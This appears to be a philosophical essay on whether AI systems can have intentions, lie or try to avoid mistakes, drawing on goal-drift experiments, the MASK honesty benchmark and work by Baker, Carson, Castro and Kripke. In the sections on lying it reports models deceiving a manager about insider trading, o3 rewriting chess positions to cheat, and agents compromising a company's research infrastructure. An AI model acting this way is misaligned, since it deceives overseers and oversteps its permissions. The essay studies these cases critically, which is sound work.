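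Getting its goals from users doesn't prevent an AI system from having intentions, any more than getting goals from an employer prevents an employee from having them. Forgetting everything between sessions rules out longer plans, but it doesn't prevent a system from intending something during a session. A patchwork of tendencies is a more serious problem, because if one tendency produces the plan and another takes over as soon as the text changes, the plan hasn't settled what the system will do.

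Long tasks provide some evidence about whether present AI systems have states that work like intentions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents affect its own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

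These rates measure skill better than commitment, because people often fail to do what they intend, and a machine can succeed by following a fixed routine. We would learn more from what agents do after a setback. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports earlier figures in which more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, which suggests some dependence on people when setbacks occur. The agent may have kept its aim throughout if the person supplied a missing fact, but if the person had to remind it what it was doing, part of the commitment was the person's.

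An agent that adopted an aim of its own would be a clearer case, but its motive could be hard to establish. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. We can't tell from that alone what the agents were after. In a hypothetical case, agents that break into a computer during a test may want the answers, or they may want to learn how the test is scored.

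Either motive would explain the break-in, so the break-in alone couldn't show which one the agents had. Ward's test suggests a way to tell: an agent that wanted the answers should stop once it had them, while an agent that wanted to know how the scoring worked should keep looking. Written reasoning is more direct evidence, but it can mislead. When the researchers who studied Claude's couplets asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, which was not how it had reached the answer. If the agents in the invented case did want to learn the scoring method, they would have an aim that nobody had assigned to them and would have found a way to pursue it, like the robot that learned to scan samples without delivering them.

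### Losing hold of a goal

Intentions, in Bratman's account, resist reconsideration. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this resistance in language model agents by putting them in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received news stories and emails that favoured an opposing goal, such as profit, but never ordered them to change course. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its original goal when left alone, and 60% under pressure, would have a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

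When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. More emphatic instructions, which called this the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its goal, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell stocks that no longer served its goal.

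To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues also replaced the agent's own earlier messages with nonsense. Agents drifted more when the record contained more nonsense, but one long filler message from the user had little effect. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever they appear to have been doing, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

Newer models do better, but they have a similar weakness. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the latest. Under pressure alone, these models barely drifted in 30 rounds. The experimenters then had them take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some identified the right goal but didn't manage to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1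 consistently resisted drifting across versions of the experiment.

An agent that drifts from its goal may still have intended to pursue it at first. If Nina came to prefer wallpaper after listening to her friend for a week, we would say that she had changed her mind. Something similar may have happened in the 2025 simulation, where the agents that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal when asked at the end. Inherited drift is harder to describe as a change of mind, because the agent adopted another agent's mistakes without being given a reason to.

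Sticking to a goal is also ambiguous evidence of intention. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the instructions after 15 rounds from maximising profit to minimising emissions, without sending a message about the change. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues count this as a failure, but an agent that had settled on profit and seen no reason to reconsider would do the same. The nonsense experiment, in which an agent filled its replies with nonsense because its earlier replies were nonsense, makes it more likely that the model was continuing a pattern than keeping to a decision.

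### Wording, chance and playing a part

People are quick to see purposes in things. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people who watched moving triangles described the movement as pursuit and escape. They accept that we can describe AI systems as if they had goals, but treat whether the systems really have intentions as a separate question. They warn that more fluent conversation may only strengthen the illusion.

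Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to their case. If slightly rephrasing a question can make a model behave very differently, its outputs are hard to see as means to a single goal. Some of their evidence is open to this objection. In one bargaining game, ChatGPT offered its partner more if it had previously played the partner's role. The larger offer could be strategic, or the earlier text may just have influenced the later answer.

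They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent, one that wants to beat you at chess, say, and another that wants to write you a poem. Or all the conversations may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case some of the varied outputs are lies. The first reply accounts for differences between conversations, but not for an agent that changes course in the middle of a conversation because someone rephrased a sentence. The second is hard to test, because almost any answer might please somebody.

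A language model's output is also partly random, so the same request can produce different plans. Perrier and Bennett argue that agents built on these models therefore lack the continuity and consistency of normal agents, and that adding memory and tools doesn't fix this. They propose measuring these properties before, during and after an agent's deployment. But differences between runs aren't evidence against intention. If we could replay Nina's Friday night, she might sometimes choose Sunday. Whether she has an intention depends on whether she sticks to Saturday once she has chosen it.

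We could test an agent in the same way by starting many copies of it just after it has written its plan, then varying the random choices and the wording of later messages. If the copies took different steps but kept arriving at the planned result, the plan would be functioning as an intention. If their results varied widely, the plan would only be text the agent had produced.

An agent that is only playing a part might still pass that test. Murray Shanahan and two co-authors proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as role-playing a character. An actor who plays Macbeth follows Macbeth's plan every night without intending to kill anyone. On this reading, the party organiser in Smallville is a character, and its plans are part of a story. The comparison works less well when the actions are real. If a man playing a burglar breaks into a real house and takes the silver, he intends to take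 it, even if he is also acting.

An actor's aim of performing well can conflict with the character's aim. To test whether the part or the goal controls an agent's behavior, an experimenter could cast it as a hopelessly forgetful party planner and give it the task of getting twenty guests to a party. The part is in control if the agent forgets to send the invitations, and the goal is in control if it sends them all and sets itself reminders. The experimenter could also remove the character halfway through the preparations, leave the plan in the file, and see whether the agent still sends the invitations.

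## Lying

A language agent that sticks to its plan may have intentions on the functional account, but it can lie only if it has the specific intention that lying requires. Baker thought that lying requires the "intent to deceive", which is also part of the traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that, on this definition, people lie when they tell someone something they believe to be false and intend that person to believe it.

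A lie need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks his comrade is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that the man is in the cemetery. The guards find him there. Ibbieta lied, even though what he said happened to be true. A lie also need not deceive anyone. If Nina tells her landlord that she has painted the kitchen when she hasn't, and he doesn't believe her, she has still lied.

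### Lies that deceive nobody

The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines a student who has cheated in an exam. The student knows that the dean is sure of his guilt, and that the dean never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. So he says "I didn't cheat", though he neither expects nor intends the dean to believe him. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie, and many conclude from such cases that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive* (Krstić 2021) distinguishes lies like the student's, where everyone already knows the truth, from those where the speaker gives himself away, for instance by blushing.

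Philosophers who leave the intention to deceive out of the definition of lying need another way to tell lies from jokes and lines in a play. Carson argues that a liar guarantees the truth of what he says, unlike a comedian on stage. He defines lying as saying something false that you don't believe, in a setting where saying it counts as guaranteeing its truth, unless you think you are giving no guarantee. Andreas Stokke argues that a liar proposes that everyone in the conversation proceed as if the statement were true. The student wants the dean to proceed this way, whatever the dean privately thinks.

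Defenders of the traditional definition reply that the student isn't lying. They argue that it is odd to guarantee something to someone you know is certain it's false, and that people can proceed as if something were true without anyone having asserted it. For example, two guests at a party may keep talking about "the man drinking a martini" when both know his glass holds something else, and neither is lying.

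If the traditional definition is right, Baker's remark about lying is correct, and she needs only her general argument that machines have no intentions to show that they can't lie. If Carson or Stokke is right, some lies involve no intent to deceive, and her remark gives no reason to think that machines can't tell such lies. She could still say that machines can't assert anything, but she would be relying on a different item on her list.

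But dropping the intent to deceive may make the definition of lying too broad. Suppose a hotel's booking program shows customers the message "only one room left" when its records list nine. The firm that runs the program intends to influence what customers believe, but the program itself has no such intention, so on the traditional definition it isn't lying. On Carson's definition, it is harder to explain why the program isn't lying. The statement is false, and customers may well take the hotel to be guaranteeing it. If the program has no beliefs, it doesn't believe the statement, and it doesn't believe that it is giving no guarantee. But Carson was surely assuming a speaker who can believe things and give guarantees, abilities that a booking program lacks.

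### Mistakes, half-truths and indifference

Suppose Nina's landlord rings to ask whether she has painted the kitchen. If she says yes because her brother told her he had finished it, and he hadn't, she has made a mistake. If she hasn't started and says "I bought the paint on Thursday", hoping he will think the job is done, she has misled him with a true statement. If she keeps quiet about the scratch on the floor, she hasn't lied about it, because she has said nothing about it. Some philosophers would say she has still deceived him, while others would say she has only kept him in the dark.

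*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers who look for deception inside language models can use such distinctions. It adds that people also say false things without lying when they joke, write fiction or play a role.

Experimenters sometimes treat an omission as a lie. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a study in which a model worked for an imaginary maker of electric vehicles. The experimenters told it to write favourable comments on a post about the company's research. Later they said auditors were investigating the company, and asked it to report any unethical requests. The model didn't mention the comments, and the experimenters called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues object that leaving something out is different from saying something false. The model may also have seen nothing unethical in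 the request.

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay "On Bullshit" describes the bullshitter as a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A liar has to keep track of what he believes is true to lead his listener away from it, while a bullshitter only wants to make a certain impression. If Nina tells the landlord that her shade of green was fashionable in the 1820s, and has no idea whether it was, she is bullshitting even if she turns out to be right.

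Critics often apply the word "bullshit" to chatbots, because a network trained to continue text produces plausible sentences, and a false sentence can be as plausible as a true one. The word fits some outputs better than others. When a model makes up the date of a minor battle, it may have no information about when the battle took place. But if it gives the right date when asked plainly, and a wrong one when that suits its instructions, its answers depend on what it has stored about the battle. Frankfurt's bullshitter also intends to impress someone and to hide his indifference to the truth, so if machines have no intentions, they can neither bullshit nor lie.

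### Morris's three requirements

In 1976, the philosopher John Morris argued that computers could lie. *Lying, computers and self-awareness* (Castro, 2020) quotes his three requirements for a lie. The speaker must assert a statement, not just say the words as people do when they read aloud from a book. The speaker must also believe something that contradicts the statement, and must want the listener to believe the statement.

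The traditional definition refers to making a statement, and Morris replaced this with asserting. Mahon (2018), in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, explains that this small change soon made Morris's last requirement, that a liar wants his listener to believe him, look redundant. Other philosophers argued that whoever asserts something is already inviting a listener to trust him.

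Morris thought a computer could meet all three requirements. According to Castro, he held that printed words are an assertion if a reader takes them as one in a meaningful context, whatever happens inside the computer. A computer can want something because a programmer can build in a bias towards it. Belief was harder to deal with, because Morris thought a computer strictly obeys its program and therefore always believes what it asserts. His solution was that it could announce one plan while following another. The hospital robot might tell a nurse that it is going to the laboratory while its stored plan takes it to the linen room. Nina would do much the same if she told her landlord she was going to paint on Saturday but had no intention of painting.

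Morris set too low a bar for assertion. Passengers may take a misprinted timetable as a statement of when the bus leaves, but the machine that printed it hasn't asserted anything. Castro similarly objects that we can't leave the matter to the reader's judgement. Castro also finds it naive to say that a machine wants something because its programmer gave it a bias. Castro is right, since even a thermostat has a bias.

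The requirement looks easier to meet if a machine pursues a result flexibly. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 kept hinting at a long yellow fruit until the user said "banana", and nobody had written the hints for it. A machine could show in the same way that it wants a listener to believe something. For example, a robot that wanted the nurse to believe its story might show her a forged delivery slip if she doubted it.

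### Castro's argument from Turing machines

Castro argues that Morris was wrong and that no computer can lie. The argument concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one at a time. Given the current symbol and the machine's internal state, fixed rules determine what it writes, how it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. Such a machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Castro takes the argument to cover neural networks too, so if it works, language models can't lie.

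In outline, the argument goes as follows:

1. A checking machine receives a record of what another machine read, what it wrote and how it moved.
2. The checker looks among its own rules for one that would have written the same symbol, and works out which state the other machine must have started in if it was following that rule.
3. The checker does the same for the movement.
4. The other machine can only have started in one state. If the checker gets two different answers, the other machine wasn't following the checker's rules, and Castro says that it has lied.
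5. Liars know that they are lying, so a lying machine would have to be able to run this check on itself.
6. When a machine checks itself, it finds the very rules it has just followed, so the two answers always agree.
7. A machine can therefore never find that it is lying, and so it can't lie.

Suppose a machine reads 0, writes 1 and moves right. Under the checker's rules, a machine that reads 0 writes 1 only if it starts from state A, and then moves right only if it starts from state B. The checker concludes that the machine has lied. But if the machine's own rules have it write 1 and move right from state C, it will find nothing wrong when it checks its own work.

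The argument goes wrong at the definition of a lie in step 4. People lie when what they say conflicts with what they believe, whereas Castro's definition compares one machine's rules with another's. By that definition, two working calculators, one set to degrees and the other to radians, could each count as lying about the sine of 30 when judged by the other's rules. Castro admits that his test would also pick out machines that merely disagree, and that someone has to decide whose rules are right. The self-check then shows only that a machine follows its own rules. If some set of rules describes everything that happens in Nina's brain, she follows those rules even when she lies to her landlord, so following one's own rules doesn't rule out lying.

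A very simple program can do what Castro says no machine can. Suppose it stores "the door is locked" and has an instruction to print the opposite, so it prints "the door is not locked". Another instruction compares the two sentences and records that they conflict, which is easy for a Turing machine because it only has to compare two stretches of tape. Castro's check would find nothing wrong, because the program followed its rules perfectly. But the program has detected that its output conflicts with its own record, which is much closer to knowing that one is lying.

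The program still isn't a liar. It doesn't intend anyone to believe that the door is open, and it would print the same sentence if nobody were there to read it. It may not even believe that the door is locked, because it does nothing with the stored sentence except reverse it. If a robot used the same record to plan its route round the locked door while telling visitors that the door was open, we would have much better reason to say that it believed one thing and said another.

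### What a model says when nothing is at stake

We can often tell what people believe from what they do. If a man tells his insurers that someone has stolen his car and then drives it to work, he doesn't believe what he told them. A chatbot mostly produces text, so experimenters who want to know whether it believes what it says have to compare some of its text with other text it produces.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. It contains about 1,500 examples, each asking a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some purpose, such as making a press statement more convincing. The experimenters also ask about the same fact three times in neutral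 terms, and they add two indirect questions if the original is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they treat the model as having no belief about the fact and don't count anything it says about that fact as a lie.

Another language model classifies each answer by which version of the fact it commits the tested model to. When people did this by hand for 150 examples, their final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases.

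A model lies, by this measure, if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answers. Whether its answer is true doesn't matter, as the poverty example shows:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Right about the fact, but lied |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Wrong about the fact, but honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Wrong about the fact, and lied by saying something true |

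In the last row, the model is in Ibbieta's position. Earlier tests often counted accurate answers as honest ones, which made more accurate models look more honest. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but to score lower for honesty (−0.60).

Among the ten models whose rates the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Newer models have since replaced these. The figures make some models look more honest than they were, because evasive answers don't count as lies. No model gave an openly honest answer in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have been evasive, or had no consistent belief, in more than a quarter.

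One could object that the neutral answers aren't the model's beliefs either, only its responses to a different prompt. To guard against this, Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, since these might have changed the model's beliefs. They also found that larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, which suggests that something fairly stable produces them.

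Another of their results is more persuasive. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Such an instruction can't supply missing knowledge, so in at least some of those examples, the models could already have given the neutral answer, and the pressure had led them to say something else.

The experimenters also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied in the answer it had just given. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. This is weaker evidence of lying than it seems, because the model may have recognised the answer as false only when it read it back.

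### Whose intention is it?

The benchmark shows much less about intention than about belief. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes an intent that the listener accept the false statement, but they don't test for this intent. Instead, they write examples in which somebody could plausibly use the answer to mislead people. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six types of pressure prompt, and in some of them the falsehood is part of the request. One type is a request to continue a draft that already contains false claims, and another is a request to write disinformation. A model that complies produces a statement it holds to be false, but the intention to deceive may belong entirely to the person who asked for it.

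Some researchers avoid the problem by defining deception without intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes this approach because it is unsettled how useful it is to attribute intentions to these models. It adapts a definition from the study of animals, in which deception is a misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. By this standard, a harmless hoverfly deceives birds by looking like a wasp. That may be a sensible way to study risks from AI, but it doesn't show that machines can lie, because hoverflies meet the same standard without lying.

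*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps intention in its definition of deception. It measures deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour separately, using harmless prompts that don't push the model to lie. This is a better way to study lying, because we can't explain a falsehood by the prompt writer's intentions if nobody asked for it.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn reported an experiment in which nobody told the model to lie. As Summerfield and colleagues describe it, the model managed an imaginary stock portfolio. A manager warned by email that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter, and another employee passed on an insider tip. When the manager later asked the model to report what it had done, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using inside information, and then gave a misleading account. People still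 disagree about how to interpret results like this.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as a sign of real language. Herb Terrace, who had hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee called Nim, then recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming AI also relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes models in mental terms that the findings don't justify.

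One of their examples is a famous story in which GPT-4 supposedly pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The prompts aren't public, so we can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

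Another example is a study of models that cheated at chess. One model, o3, tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might equally have been playing badly.

A control for the insider-trading study would be to give the model an innocent reason for a trade and then ask it to explain the trade. Models often give inaccurate accounts of how they reached an answer, as Claude did when it described adding numbers by carrying the one. If the model misreported innocent reasons just as often, its misleading report to the manager would be poor evidence of concealment.

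The criticism is strongest against claims about how often models deceive people, but Scheurer and his co-authors offered their result only as proof that the behaviour exists. That is the right kind of evidence against Baker's claim that no machine could ever lie, because a single genuine lie would refute it. Without controls, though, we can't tell whether their example is genuine.

MASK answers some of these objections. It reports rates instead of anecdotes, and its neutral questions show what the same model says without pressure. Summerfield and colleagues could reply that the pressure prompts cue the falsehoods, as Nim's trainers cued his signs. Some of the prompts do, but cueing matters less for lying than for language. An ape hasn't composed a sentence if a trainer prompts each sign, but a press officer who tells reporters something she knows to be false has lied even if her manager ordered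 her to. A model that was following an instruction may therefore still have been lying.

### What people call a lie

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether ordinary people would say that a robot had lied. He recruited 399 people in the United States online and kept 333 after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks, answered too quickly or weren't native English speakers. Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to see her, Ken says she isn't in the hotel. Some participants were told that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In half the versions the manager was in her office, and in the rest she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he said was true.

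When Ken's statement was false, 92% of participants said he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In every version, roughly three quarters or more thought Ken intended to deceive the guest, though when the statement was true they were more likely to say this of the human than of the robot. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

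In the experiment, most people didn't reserve the word "lie" for human beings, and they applied it to true statements, as the traditional definition does. When Ken's statement was false, about 10% more people said that he had lied than said that he intended to deceive the guest. Some people may therefore not think a lie requires that intention.

However, in the story the robot *thinks* the manager is in her office and *knows* that she doesn't want to be disturbed, so anyone who accepts the story has already accepted that the robot has beliefs. Similarly, most people would say that a dragon that burns down a village for fun is cruel. Their answers would show us what they mean by "cruel", but not whether dragons exist.

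Kneer accepts that robots may not have intentions on demanding philosophical accounts, but he thinks this hardly matters in practice, because ordinary ideas about the mind determine how we treat robots. He is right that these ideas have effects. People who blame a robot for a lie may put too little blame on whoever used it to deceive, for instance in a political smear campaign, and he reports other experiments that found this. But popular judgement can't settle whether a robot has intentions. It also isn't uniform, since people who accept that a robot's painting is art still tend to deny that the robot intended to make a painting.

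### Four false statements

Suppose someone holds a hairdryer to the hospital robot's thermometer, and the robot tells a nurse that the ward is at 40 degrees. The robot has reported what its sensor indicated, so its statement is an error on every definition. If the person with the hairdryer wanted to fool the nurse, she has used the robot to deceive him, but she hasn't lied, because she made no statement.

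False citations are harder to classify. If a chatbot supports a claim with an article that doesn't exist, we first need to know whether it had any belief about the article. One could ask it several times, in new conversations, whether the article exists. If its answers vary, it probably had no belief either way, and on the traditional definition it didn't lie. Seana Shiffrin, however, holds that people lie if they assert something without qualification when they have no view about whether it is true. If chatbots can assert things at all, many false citations would be lies on her view, though Frankfurt's term "bullshit" seems to suit them better. If the chatbot consistently says the article doesn't exist, and cites it only when a user insists on a source, it looks much more like a liar.

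The strongest candidate for a lie is a statement that contradicts the model's own reasoning. In the insider-trading study, the model's reasoning mentioned the truth and gave a motive for hiding it. But written reasoning doesn't always produce the answer, so an experimenter should delete the sentence about not admitting the trade and see whether the report becomes honest. The experimenter could also tell the model that the manager has already read the tip and knows about the trade. If the model then admitted the trade, that would suggest its earlier report was meant to make the manager believe something false. If it kept denying the trade, it would be more like Carson's student, or it might just be repeating itself.

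Whether a false statement made at a user's request is a lie depends partly on who will hear it. If a user tells a chatbot to say that the Moon is made of cheese, nobody lies when it does, since the user knows what he asked for. If he asks it to draft a letter falsely telling his insurers that his car has been stolen, and then signs and sends it, he is the one who lies to them. The chatbot is at most a ghostwriter, and it may not know that the story is false. But suppose a company instructs a chatbot to tell customers that a heater is safe, and the same instructions mention that the heater has caught fire in tests. A human employee who told customers this would be lying, even if she was only following instructions. Whether the chatbot is lying depends on whether it intends the customers to believe it. One sign of that intention would be that it invents an innocent explanation when a customer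 mentions a rumour about fires.

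## Trying to avoid mistakes

The second item on Baker's list is that computers can't try to avoid mistakes, though she never denied that they make them. Her reason was that "trying to avoid mistakes entails intending to conform to some normative rule", and she thought computers have no intentions. A normative rule is a rule about how something ought to be done, such as a rule of spelling.

Baker's case of the computer that answers for its neighbour depends on that computer making a mistake, and she wrote in the same passage that machines seem "always both logically and physically liable to error". A machine can make mistakes without trying to avoid them, just as a clock can be ten minutes slow without having tried to be on time. But the clock is slow only by a standard that people apply to it, and if every machine is like the clock, machines have no standards of their own to meet.

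Her premise that trying to avoid a mistake requires intending to conform to a rule is less obvious than it looks. A four-year-old who says "mouses", hears herself and changes it to "mice" is trying to avoid a mistake. She couldn't state a rule about plurals, and may only want to talk as her mother does. If intending to conform to a rule means having the rule in mind as a rule, the child has no such intention and the premise is false. The premise may well be true if it is enough to intend to do what the rule in fact requires, but then a machine would need much less to satisfy it.

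### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950) answered the opposite complaint, that machines can never make mistakes. He traced it to a confusion between two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault keeps a machine from behaving as designed. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine's output is false, which is possible only if the output means something. A machine that works as designed can still make errors of conclusion, for example by repeatedly printing "0 = 1".

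Philosophers often discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions with no physical parts that could fail. By definition, these can't make errors of functioning, and Turing agreed that in this sense machines never make mistakes. But they can still make errors of conclusion. For example, a machine might draw general conclusions from particular cases, as scientists do. Any such method will sometimes lead to a false result, even if the machine works perfectly.

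The two standards can conflict. Turing imagined a machine that has to pass for a human in typed conversation. Perfect arithmetic would reveal that it is a machine, so it would deliberately get some sums wrong. If a fault made it answer one of those sums correctly, that would be an error of functioning, because its design calls for a wrong answer.

### The adding machine that says 44

A toddler who pushes a bishop along a diagonal conforms to a rule of chess without following it. Her sister, who is playing a game, follows the rule. She may make the same movement, but she makes it because of the rule, and she would move the bishop back if she found she had put it on a square of the wrong colour. Turing drew a similar distinction between rules of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", and laws of behaviour, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. People can be conscious of a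 rule of conduct and act on it, and because they can also break it, it makes sense to try to keep it.

Baker says in a footnote that if her argument is correct, phrases such as "following heuristics" aren't literally true of computers. On her view, a computer can only conform to rules, not follow them. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) seems to support her, because he argued that a machine's behaviour doesn't even determine which rule it is meant to conform to.

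Suppose someone finds what looks like an old adding machine, with no manual. It gives the right total for every sum she tries until she adds 200 and 100, when it displays 44. It may be a broken adding machine, or it may be working perfectly and computing a different function, which agrees with addition whenever the total is below 256. Many simple processors store a number in eight binary digits, which can represent only 0 to 255, and start again from 0 after that, so 200 + 100 gives 44. Kripke's own example was an invented function called "quus", which agrees with "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

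Opening the case may not settle the matter, because one designer might consider a gear that slips on large numbers a fault, while another might have put it there on purpose. We can't say that the machine is meant to compute whatever it is disposed to display, because its faults affect those dispositions, and it would then never make a mistake. Nor can we say that it is meant to compute what it would display if nothing went wrong, because we are trying to find out what counts as going wrong. Kripke concluded that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended.

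This helps Baker less than it seems to, because Kripke raised the same doubt about people. Nina has done only finitely many sums, and she is disposed to make mistakes. It is hard to say what fact about her makes it true that she has always meant addition by "plus", rather than a function that gives different answers only for numbers she has never added. If the argument shows that machines follow no rules, it may also show that Nina follows none.

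Fenoglio takes such arguments to show that no fact about an isolated system determines what norms apply to it. On this view, the norms that make a chatbot's outputs correct or incorrect still come from the people who use it, however capable it becomes. But trying to avoid mistakes requires at most an intention to conform to a norm, and one can intend to conform to a norm that only other people enforce. For example, a schoolboy learning French can try to spell words correctly even though he has no say in how they are spelled.

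### Designers, selection and learning

Kripke's appeal to the designer works well for calculators. If the manual specifies eight-bit arithmetic, 44 is the right answer. A trained network has no such manual for its internal states. The engineers who train a language model choose the data and how to score its outputs, but they don't decide what each internal state is for. And if only the designers' purposes count, a critic can say that the machine's mistakes are failures to do what *they* wanted.

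The philosopher Ruth Millikan appeals to history instead. Roughly, she holds that a thing's function is the effect earlier things of its kind had that explains why they were reproduced. A heart's function is to pump blood because our ancestors' hearts helped them survive by pumping it. A heart that stops is failing to perform its function, even though nobody designed it.

Millikan applied this to Kripke's puzzle using the example of male hoverflies, which chase passing females. A male turns by an angle that depends on how fast the female's image moves across his eye. Countless rules fit all the turns hoverflies have made so far, just as countless functions fit all the sums Nina has done. But Millikan argues that only one of these rules explains why the turns led to females, and so to more hoverflies. So a hoverfly that turns too far has made a mistake, regardless of how anybody interprets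 it.

Turing had already compared the teaching of a machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. If Millikan is right, training, like evolution, could give a network's states functions that nobody wrote down, and the states could then fail to perform them.

Such a history can still leave it unclear what the mistake is. Dretske's example was a bacterium that contains tiny magnets and can't survive in water rich in oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field points partly downwards, so the magnets guide the bacterium away from the surface. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby the wrong way round, the bacterium swims up and dies. We could say that it misrepresented where the oxygen-free water was, or that it correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field and was unlucky. Slater's objection about the robot and the red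 lamp raises the same problem.

Dretske thought the problem became more manageable if a creature could reach the same internal state by several routes and learn new ones. Suppose the robot learns to turn round at a red light, a drawn bolt or a handle that won't move, and later learns a fourth sign. All these signs indicate a locked door, so it becomes hard to claim that the state is only about red lights. A language model encounters the same fact in many wordings, so in this respect it is better placed than the bacterium.

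These accounts explain how a machine could get something wrong without a person having to say so. They don't explain how it could try to get it right, because the hoverfly that turns too far may do nothing to correct the turn. To try, the machine itself has to compare what it has done with the standard and do something different if the two don't match.

### From a thermostat to a language model

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but doesn't correct its own errors. If its sensor reads three degrees too low, it will overheat the room all winter, and nothing in the thermostat will change as a result.

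Some computer memory corrects its own errors. In the simplest scheme, it stores each binary digit three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If radiation flips one copy, giving 101, the memory follows the majority and restores 111. But if radiation flips two copies, giving 001, the same rule produces 000, which makes the error worse. The memory has one response to one kind of error and no way of looking for another. It would be odd to say that the memory was trying to avoid mistakes, though its engineers were.

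A program that checks its own proofs is a better candidate. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so exact that a program can test every step against the rules of logic. By itself, the checker only accepts or rejects steps. But if engineers connect it to a program that proposes steps and responds to each rejection by looking for a different way to reach the theorem, the combined system behaves like the hospital robot at the blocked corridor. It applies a standard to its own work and keeps looking for ways to meet it, so on a functional account of intention we can reasonably say that it is trying to avoid invalid steps.

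Language models can now write very long proofs in this form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But a checker doesn't catch every kind of mistake. If somebody mistypes the theorem, a system that depends on the checker may produce a valid proof of a different statement.

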